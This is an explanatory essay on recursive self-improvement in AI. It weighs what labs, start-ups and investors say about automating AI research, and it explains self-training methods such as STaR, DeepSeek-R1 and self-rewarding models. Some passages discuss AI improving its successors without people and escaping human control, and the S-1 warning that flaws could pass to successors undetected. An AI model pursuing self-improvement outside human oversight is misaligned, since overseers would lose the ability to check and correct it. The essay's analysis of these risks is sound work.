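# Recursive self-improvement: are investors funding AI models meant to replace their own developers?

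## What is recursive self-improvement, and what exactly is being claimed?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build a better one still. The idea dates from the 1960s, when it was pure speculation. By 2026, frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, were using the phrase about their own work. In a November 2026 video for prospective shareholders, Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, said its efficiency gains "can accelerate even further as we approach recursive self-improvement", according to a transcript by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

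The claim associated with recursive self-improvement is roughly that AI companies want models that can do the work of the people who now build models, including training the next model, and that investors are funding this work. Once such models exist, the claim goes, the developers become unnecessary, and each model produces a better successor faster than the last one did.

People usually make only part of this claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that by the end of 2028 it will probably be possible to ask an AI system to make a better version of itself and have it do so "completely autonomously", Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but that the process still needed people, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. Richard Socher argued that "AI is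 code, and AI can code" in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), when he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up in the field.

There are four statements in here, and each needs its own evidence:

- labs aim at models that build models;
- investors pay for that aim;
- such models would replace the developers;
- the gains would compound, so that each improvement makes the next one bigger or quicker.

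A company's plans are fairly easy to document, but they prove little about whether they will work. It is harder than it looks to tell what investors intend to fund, because a lab that raises money also sells chatbots and coding tools, and a shareholder may care only about those products.

"Replace" is vague too. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), collects sixty years of attempts to define such terms. The most useful here are the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's milestones. AIs reach "adequacy" when they can just barely keep a field going with no people in it. They reach "parity" when removing them would slow the work more than removing all the people would. They reach "supremacy" when the work would go better without people. A lab could pass parity and still have good reason to keep its whole staff.

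Whether AI progress compounds, with each improvement speeding up the next, is a separate question from whether AI replaces developers. A lab might automate all its researchers' work and find that progress barely speeds up because it doesn't have enough chips. Progress could also compound for years while thousands of developers keep their jobs.

### How a lab builds a model

AI research and development covers all the work of making a new model. At a frontier lab, the steps go roughly in this order, though teams move back and forth between them.

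1. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a better way to pick training examples, and decide which ones deserve a test. Skill at that choice goes by the name of research taste. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, drawing on Anthropic's own account, describes it as the one gap that keeps people in the loop.
2. They try the ideas out in experiments, mostly by writing code and training small models. An AI that can program could write the code, start the runs and read off the results. Models already do much of the coding: at Anthropic, by the company's own count, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the codebase, Fortune (2026) reported.
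3. Other teams gather and filter data. A model can do the filtering, and it can also write new examples and new practice tasks.
4. In pretraining, the new network learns to predict very large amounts of text. People plan the run and step in when something breaks. An AI could do both jobs, but it would have to wait for the calculations to finish like anyone else.
5. Post-training is further training that shapes behaviour and skill. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. The verifier is whatever decides that an output is good, and it may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model. So an AI can supply the tasks and the scores here as well as the answers.
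6. The lab tests the result for ability and for dangerous behaviour. A model can write and mark many of these tests, provided the lab trusts the marker.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it, notes that the training stages after pretraining have started to match and exceed it in the computing power they use. A model can most easily produce its own training material in these later stages.

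AI labs use computing power, or compute, in two ways. Training compute is what a lab uses to train the model it releases, and experiment compute is what it uses beforehand to try out ideas. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Willison transcribed an example from Anthropic's video for investors, in which a model needs 100 units of compute. With a method that is four times as efficient, a lab can train the same model with 25 units, or use the full 100 to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

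Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times more compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, warning that each factor is uncertain. An AI researcher inside a lab can work on the algorithms straight away, whereas adding chips requires factories, electricity and money. This difference explains the interest in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone while the stock of chips stays fixed.

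The speed of any such loop would depend on its generation time, the time one cycle takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this as a neglected quantity. It might matter because, if every cycle includes a long pretraining run, good ideas cannot make the cycle shorter than that run. While people still do the work, a more immediate quantity is uplift, meaning how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it.

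### From Good's explosion to seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

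The argument depends on an unstated assumption. For the chain to keep going, each machine has to be better at designing machines than the last, by enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. The philosopher David Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis in 2010; in the wording that Cunningham quotes, increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. That could easily be false. Good also started from a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, so his argument is of little use for understanding a machine that is excellent at programming but has poor research taste.

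Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the abstract of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), which came out as a book chapter in 2007. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" starts out much less intelligent than Good's machine. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it as a program of perhaps minimal intelligence that rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until it reaches or passes human level. In the December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM", slang for a sudden runaway. Yudkowsky thought steady progress at a human pace was the least likely outcome. The partial loops of 2026 do not test that prediction, since people still run them.

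Today's models also fit the seed AI picture badly. A language model's ability sits mainly in billions of numbers set during training, so rewriting a few lines of its source code does not make it more capable. In practice, a better model comes from another round of the six steps above.

On a stricter reading of Yudkowsky, a system must get better at *improving*, not just at tasks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply that test in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly passed it. However, they consider only the AI system itself. A lab that uses this year's model to write the code for next year's has arguably become better at improving its models, even if no model in the series ever modified its own workings.

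### The dispute over the word

Researchers at the evaluation organisation METR (2026) sorted current uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" and found little agreement. Some people, including Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it whenever a model's abilities feed back into making models better. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it to mean a fully autonomous process. METR's researchers stopped using the term in their own technical work and instead ask how strong the feedback is.

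These usages refer to different things: whether AI helps at all, how fast progress is, and whether people are still in control. Clark has used the term in two senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Favaro in June 2026, reserves it for a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that nobody has achieved this and that it is not inevitable. In a newsletter the same month, which Cunningham quotes, Clark distinguished that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the labs' productivity. Forethought's paper uses the broadest definition, which includes cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly die out.

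In September 2026, the Associated Press asked two academics about recursive self-improvement in a report that ABC News ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Thickstun added that past attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Aguirre thinks that research gets faster as AI does more of it, and that the labs are now much closer to the big leaps.

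They disagree less about the present than it might seem. The same report gives Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. That is recursive self-improvement in Thickstun's everyday sense, but it falls short of the sense used in *When AI builds itself*. Aguirre is worried about what the other 74% will look like in two years, and choosing between the definitions doesn't answer that question.

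Because the term is used loosely, evidence for the modest version is easily mistaken for evidence of the dramatic one. According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), the term took off on social media after Anthropic's June report. The figures in Anthropic's report mostly measured how much code engineers produced, and many observers objected that agents carrying out engineers' requests are a long way from agents running the whole endeavour. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw "some marketing" in the report along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Both seem right. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Fortune put its value at almost $1 trillion.

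The broad meaning is more practical, as long as "autonomous" marks the special case in which the loop needs no people. Under the broad meaning, the existence of recursive self-improvement is fairly unremarkable, and the debate is about how strong the effect is. Good measurements of that are scarce. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, Chen and colleagues (2026) call measurement good enough for governance the field's "most underpopulated niche".

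### Code, data and groups of agents

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve AI and compare them to genes, culture and the division of labour in human history.

The obvious route to self-improvement is for a model to find better code or designs, such as an improved network architecture, training method or chip layout, that benefit the next model. Limited forms of this already exist, including automated searches over network designs and AI help with chip design. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model guides a search through possible programs, has found new algorithms.

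AI can also improve through the data it produces, which can include anything that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a page of notes. The classic case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its network suggested promising moves, a search looked further ahead and found better ones, and the network then trained on the search results. Repeating this made AlphaZero superhuman while its underlying design stayed fixed. Genewein and colleagues think language models may already be doing something similar, since a model that reasons for longer can produce better answers than it would give at once, and those answers can train its successor.

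The remaining route is cooperation between agents. Agents that specialise use fewer resources, and the resources saved can be used to run more agents, which can specialise further. The authors are unsure about this route. Today's groups of agents seem to gain mostly from working in parallel, and there are arguments on both sides about whether specialisation will ever matter much.

Only part of this is self-training, which means training a model on data, tasks or scores that the model itself produced, as with AlphaZero. A model that looks up an old proof is reusing data, and one that writes a faster training program for its successor is producing a tool. Neither is self-training, because no model is trained on the proof or the program. A group of agents counts as self-training only if the lab feeds their work back into training.

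Self-training also leaves much of the developers' work to people. AlphaZero generated its own training games, but people designed its network, search and training procedure. A model starts to take over that work when it improves the code and designs, and chooses which improvements to try.

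## Do AI companies and their investors aim to replace AI developers?

In early 2023 Anthropic showed investors a pitch deck that described a planned model, "Claude-next", as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". TechCrunch obtained the deck, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) relayed its contents. Anthropic wanted $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion on Claude-next, which was to be ten times more powerful than the AI of the day.

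That phrase means less than it seems to. TechCrunch linked it to constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. This is self-training, but people still design the method, write the code and run the training.

Another line in the deck comes closer to the claim. Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Such a lead could come from each model helping to build the next, or from the leader earning the most money and buying the most chips. So far nobody has such a lead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic itself struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026.

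### Start-ups founded to automate AI research

By 2026 some founders were openly pitching self-improving AI to investors. Recursive Superintelligence launched publicly in May, having raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, leads it with seven co-founders, several of them from Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested.

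GV, an investor in Recursive, wrote that the company is building systems that run experiments to improve their own capabilities, instead of "relying on human engineers to hand-design optimizations". Such a system would find its own weaknesses, write its own benchmarks (the standard tests that researchers use to compare models) and rewrite its own code. The first goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI before moving on to drugs, batteries and fusion power. GV is describing systems that would come up with ideas, run experiments and test models, which is a large part of an AI researcher's job.

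The plan resembles what I. J. Good described, and GV endorses the claim in its post about as directly as an investor could. The endorsement is a bit weaker than it looks, though, because a company can automate the task of designing optimisations by hand without eliminating its engineers' jobs. In the same post, GV calls the best companies "human capital companies at their core", describes the founders' achievements at length and ends by telling readers that Recursive is hiring. None of this contradicts the long-term aim, because people have to build the system first. But for now, GV's money pays for a small group of researchers and a very large amount of computing.

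In July 2026, Recursive announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement to buy cloud computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business (Amazon, 2026). The sum equals 63% of what Recursive raised in May. Socher, pointing to early benchmark results, said that the system's advantage over human optimisation would compound as the research loops ran autonomously. Jason Bennett, who heads AWS's business with start-ups, said that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute". Both could be right, but AWS would also benefit if the loop needed a great many experiments to produce small gains.

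Two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil, which raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation in June 2026. Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins led the round and Nvidia took part, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). Mirendil wants to build AI that does an AI researcher's job, from planning an experiment and tuning its settings to testing the resulting model and starting the next training run. It plans to sell this AI to other organisations. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz says the big labs have every incentive to keep such tools to themselves, so "there has to be an independent company". Anthropic's terms of service, for example, forbid customers from using its tools to build competing services.

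A typical customer might be a university biology lab that wants its own model for finding drug targets but has no machine-learning team. Mirendil's product would not put anyone there out of work, because the lab was never going to hire developers to do the job. The founders do promise to automate most of what a researcher does, but they don't promise to remove people from the process, since they think people can supervise the self-improvement loop.

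The valuations are limited evidence that investors believe in recursive self-improvement. Recursive and Mirendil raised $850 million between them, equal to about 0.4% of the roughly $202 billion that venture investors put into AI companies in 2025, according to a Crunchbase count cited by The Next Web. Investors have also put more money into companies that were led by well-known researchers but had no product. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $6 billion at a $32 billion valuation, and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Recursive's valuation may reflect its founders' reputations as much as investors' belief in recursive self-improvement.

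### What the large labs have announced

The large labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use AI in their research, but The Next Web points out that their businesses depend on selling models and access to them. They have also been fairly open about wanting to automate the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, starts from the observation that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers.

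OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that the company expected to have AI with the research skills of an intern by September 2026 and of a full researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern milestone, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026). The announcement is good evidence of what OpenAI wants but weak evidence of what its system can do, because OpenAI both set the target and judged the result, and interns vary a lot. The 2028 goal matters more for the claim that these models are meant to replace their developers, because a lab could run as many copies of a fully skilled artificial researcher as its chips allowed, and each copy would do work that OpenAI now hires people for.

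OpenAI has since added a qualification. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, calls people central to AI development and says that the company's reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). This is just about compatible with the 2028 goal, because thousands of automated researchers could work under human managers who still decide what to build. But a lab in that position would have solved most of the technical problem of running the self-improvement loop without people, and keeping them in it would be largely a policy choice.

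In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no people involved at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* explains that a lab with such a system would never need its engineers to build another one. The article adds that some other staff might stay longer than the programmers, because it may be some time before an AI can do tasks such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

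Clark's numbers are a forecast, not a company target. Anthropic is ambivalent about recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 it wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and it placed "closing the loop", the stage at which Claude improves future versions of Claude, at an unspecified future date. That same month it called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft have each set out plans to increasingly automate AI development under human oversight, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

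Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon but added that current models pose little risk and that the worry is about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

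Some people suspected a stunt, because Anthropic was about to sell shares. State of AI called this unlikely, since a bank selling shares doesn't want headlines about the end of humanity. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made a similar point by drafting mock risk warnings for the share sale. Coxon helped to train the models, so the resignation is decent evidence that the labs are heading towards self-improving AI, though not evidence about what shareholders want.

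### What Anthropic tells shareholders

The best source on this question is a company's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders. Directors are legally liable for its contents, so they have reason to be more careful than they would be in an interview. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it twice in early November.

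In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic described its research as a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. It said that Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates tests and safety audits, and writes and reviews code, while engineers spend more time directing and checking it. The company believes that its internal use of computing power "compounds these gains, continuously accelerating our pace of development", according to the filing, which Rai quotes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It expects this to strengthen its lead over competitors. This repeats the argument of the 2023 pitch deck, but Anthropic now gives the use of AI to build AI as the reason for the lead.

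So anyone who read Anthropic's IPO filing before buying shares knew that the company planned to use AI to help build AI. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warned that its models could pass on flaws to their successors in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

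Readers of Anthropic's IPO filing disagree about how central recursive self-improvement is to its business plan. Mowshowitz concludes that it is the core of the plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at it. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* describes a more ordinary strategy, in which Anthropic wins more business customers, uses their feedback to improve its models, and reinvests the revenue in research, talent and computing. Anthropic also told investors that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025.

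These two readings fit together fairly well, since Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic means to stay ahead and the Tribune describes the customers Anthropic means to sell to. For a shareholder, automating AI research is worth paying for mostly because it might produce a better product for that enormous market. AI researchers' wages are tiny by comparison, so no investor would value a company at a trillion dollars for saving them.

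### What the money buys

Anthropic's accounts support the view that most of the money is going into computing power and that customers are paying for much of it. The company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026) attributes the change to about $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

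More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. The Tribune reported that around 250 of them had brought in at least $10 million. These businesses pay for Claude because it is useful to them now, and many shareholders may want only a share of that revenue.

Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money by the middle of 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion in total by 30 June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures from the filing that Mowshowitz collected. The difference is $9.4 billion. Revenue from 2025 and the first half of 2026 came to about $21 billion, so customers seem to have covered most of the company's spending up to then. Because most of the investors' money was unspent, it is hard to say that they had already funded the replacement of developers or any other large project.

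By 10 November, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. Much of this runs as far as 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion from its share offering and a simultaneous private sale of shares, enough to pay for about that one year. The $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under agreements without a fixed sum, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains.

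This is the strongest evidence against the idea that investors are mainly funding the replacement of developers, but it doesn't settle the matter. The same chips can serve customers and run research experiments. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* notes that Anthropic needs the capacity both for training models and for running them. The total of the commitments doesn't show how much is for serving customers and how much is for research. Automated researchers would also need a great deal of computing power, so a lab that was serious about them would sign contracts like these too.

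Many of the investors are also suppliers, which makes their motives harder to judge. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale, and Google and Amazon already own shares. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips, have invested in Recursive, and Nvidia has also invested in Mirendil. For these companies, an investment can pay off through orders for chips and cloud services even if no AI ever replaces a researcher.

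### Who is still hiring

Rai reports that Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, to about 5,300 by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. If the company were already replacing its people, its headcount should have fallen or grown slowly. These figures include staff such as salespeople and lawyers, so they could hide a fall in the number of people who develop models. Nothing in Anthropic's public strategy suggests such a fall, since it plans to keep spending on talent.

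Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its staff. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times what it had been in the last quarter of 2024, and revenue per employee rose roughly 17-fold. Anthropic partly credits Claude, saying that its employees can use several AI agents for work that would traditionally have needed a larger team. If that is true, AI is already replacing people at Anthropic, in the sense that the company has not hired people it otherwise would have. Headcount figures cannot confirm this, because nobody knows how many people Anthropic would have employed without Claude, when it might also have grown less and needed fewer.

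Spending on AI agents has started to rival spending on people. The value of Claude's work inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, passed the company's monthly staff costs in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. This comparison overstates spending on Claude relative to staff, because Anthropic doesn't pay list prices for its own model and the staff costs exclude pay in shares. Still, growth that fast would soon outweigh both factors.

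OpenAI expects something similar. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told a machine-learning conference in Seoul in 2026 that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, the company's coding agent, as the company spends on hiring researchers, The Information reported. By October, according to OpenAI, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth by usage were each using at least $23,000 worth. The median comes to $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. But Chen was describing a budget that grows alongside the payroll, and he did not say that spending on Codex would replace spending on researchers.

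OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, so they may have answered carelessly. But the answers do mean that many of OpenAI's researchers regard agents and colleagues as partial substitutes, which is more than the company has conceded publicly. Meanwhile, OpenAI was adding people in at least one area. The work time it recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires.

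Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the same conference in Seoul that researchers need not fear for their jobs. Narayanan thinks AI lacks the creativity for major breakthroughs, so people will spend more of their time on ideas and hypotheses while AI runs the experiments. This division of work matches what the labs report about their work in 2026, but it fits less well with OpenAI's goal for 2028, because a full researcher also comes up with ideas.

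The aim of automating AI research is well documented. OpenAI has published dates for it, Recursive and Mirendil exist to do it, and Anthropic presents AI-built AI to its shareholders as a competitive advantage. GV has said that it is funding this work. Investors put far more money into Anthropic after it told them about this work, but we can only infer that they meant to fund it, and most of them could have bought shares for Claude's revenue alone. It is also an inference that any of these companies wants to get rid of its developers, and their hiring in 2026 suggested otherwise.

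## How can a model train on its own output?

Making training material is one of the easier parts of a developer's job to hand to a model. A model can learn from its own answers because they vary from one try to the next, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If something can pick out the better attempts, the model can train on those, and its typical attempt then moves closer to what used to be its best.

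### The basic loop

Almost every method of self-training follows the same steps:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A verifier scores each attempt.
3. The attempts with high scores become training data.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it produces attempts like those more often.
5. The updated model goes back to step 1.

Suppose the problem is 47 + 38, and a weak model writes out its working four times.

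| Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 85 | 1 |
| 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5. Then 4 + 3 = 7. | 75 | 0 |
| 7 + 8 = 15 and 4 + 3 = 7, so write 7 and then 15. | 715 | 0 |
| 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 2. Then 4 + 3 = 6, and 6 + 2 = 8. | 85 | 1 |

The verifier compares only the final answer with 85. The simplest version of the loop trains only on the two successes. A common refinement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also uses the failures. It subtracts the average score, here 0.5, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, also 0.5. Each success then counts as +1 and each failure as −1. Training makes every step of the successful attempts slightly more likely and every step of the failures slightly less likely. One update changes very little, but over thousands of sums the model should make fewer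 carrying errors.

In the last row, two mistakes cancelled out and gave the right answer, so the loop rewarded both. This happens too rarely with sums to matter much, but a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with five options earns the reward a fifth of the time.

The scores also have to differ. If all four attempts had failed, the model would have had no successful attempt to imitate, and if all four had succeeded, GRPO would not have favored any of them over the others. So a model learns mostly from problems it solves some of the time, and much of the later research is about finding such problems.

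Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the aim of reinforcement learning with checkable answers as a single formula:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{*})\sim D,\;\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(y,y^{*})\,\big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.
- $D$ is the collection of problems, each with a question $x$ and a correct answer $y^{*}$.
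- $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model itself, seen as a probability for every response it might give to $x$, and $y$ is one such response.
- $r(y,y^{*})$ is the verifier's score: 1 if the response matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over problems and responses, so $J$ is the model's average score.

Training looks for the $\theta$ that maximizes $J$. In the worked example, the model's average score on that sum, estimated from the four attempts, is about 0.5. In the simplest version, people supply everything in the formula except the model's responses. The methods below differ mainly in how much of the rest the model supplies.

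### Opponents and reasoning

Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, trained AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, on games against itself, giving it the rules of Go but no human games. It played both sides, and the rules determined the winner. It played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, whereas the previous version had played 30 million over several months. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion.

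Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero kept improving and after 40 days also outperformed "Master", the version that had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie. The Elo scale rates players by their results, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, according to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*.

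Go suits this kind of training unusually well. Its rules determine the winner correctly every time and take almost no computation to apply. The opponent also improves exactly as fast as the player, so the games never become too easy. Most tasks people give a language model have neither advantage.

Language models can be tested on questions with known answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used such questions to train a model on its own reasoning. People supplied thousands of questions with correct answers, but only a few examples with the reasoning written out. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. Where the model failed, they showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had not seen the answer.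 Each round started again from the original GPT-J with a new set of examples.

At first GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. A model trained without written reasoning reached 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5%, about level with a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger. It did much worse on grade-school word problems, where 36 rounds, plus 10 more with hints, raised the score only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

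STaR's loop stops helping once the model can't solve any new problems in its training set, because the model learns nothing from problems it fails to solve. Hints delay this. The model also needs some initial ability, and GPT-2, an older and weaker model, had too little for the loop to work even on arithmetic.

### Checkable answers on a larger scale

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers to a large model. For a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, people provided problems, answers and scoring rules, but no human-written or model-written examples of reasoning. The model generated every attempt at the problems and learned whatever way of reasoning scored well. It reasoned strongly, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages, perhaps because scoring the final answer does little to encourage clear writing.

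*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fixed this in the main model. It collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. Then it had the model write answers, selected the good ones, and trained the model on them along with material for other skills such as writing. A second stage of reinforcement learning was meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. These changes involved people in the training again, mostly to define what a good answer should look like.

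The finished R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 97.3% on MATH-500, another set of competition problems, according to *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*. Newer models have beaten both scores, but R1 was the first model with openly published weights to match OpenAI's o1, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

The rounds in R1's training are hard to count. Each update in a reinforcement learning run is a small pass through the loop, and a run contains a great many updates, but the step most like STaR, retraining on selected answers, happened once. R1 is therefore good evidence that the loop works on a large model, but not of how many times a lab could usefully repeat the whole process.

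### Models that mark their own answers

For tasks with no correct answer to check against, such as writing a wedding speech, labs usually ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead had the model score its own responses, and used those scores as $r$ in the formula.

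The researchers began by training Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests. The model in training wrote four responses to each request and scored each response out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model to favour the former.

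On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of these comparisons after the initial training on human data, 15.38% after one round of training on its own scores, and 20.44% after a second. Its agreement with human rankings of response pairs also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. This increase matters more for recursive self-improvement than the win rate does, because better scoring produces better training data for the next round.

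The improvement in marking was small, however, and part of the rise in the win rate may come from the average response more than doubling in length, since judges tend to rate longer responses higher. The model hardly improved at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues stopped before the gains ran out, so the experiment doesn't show when that would happen, although they expected it would.

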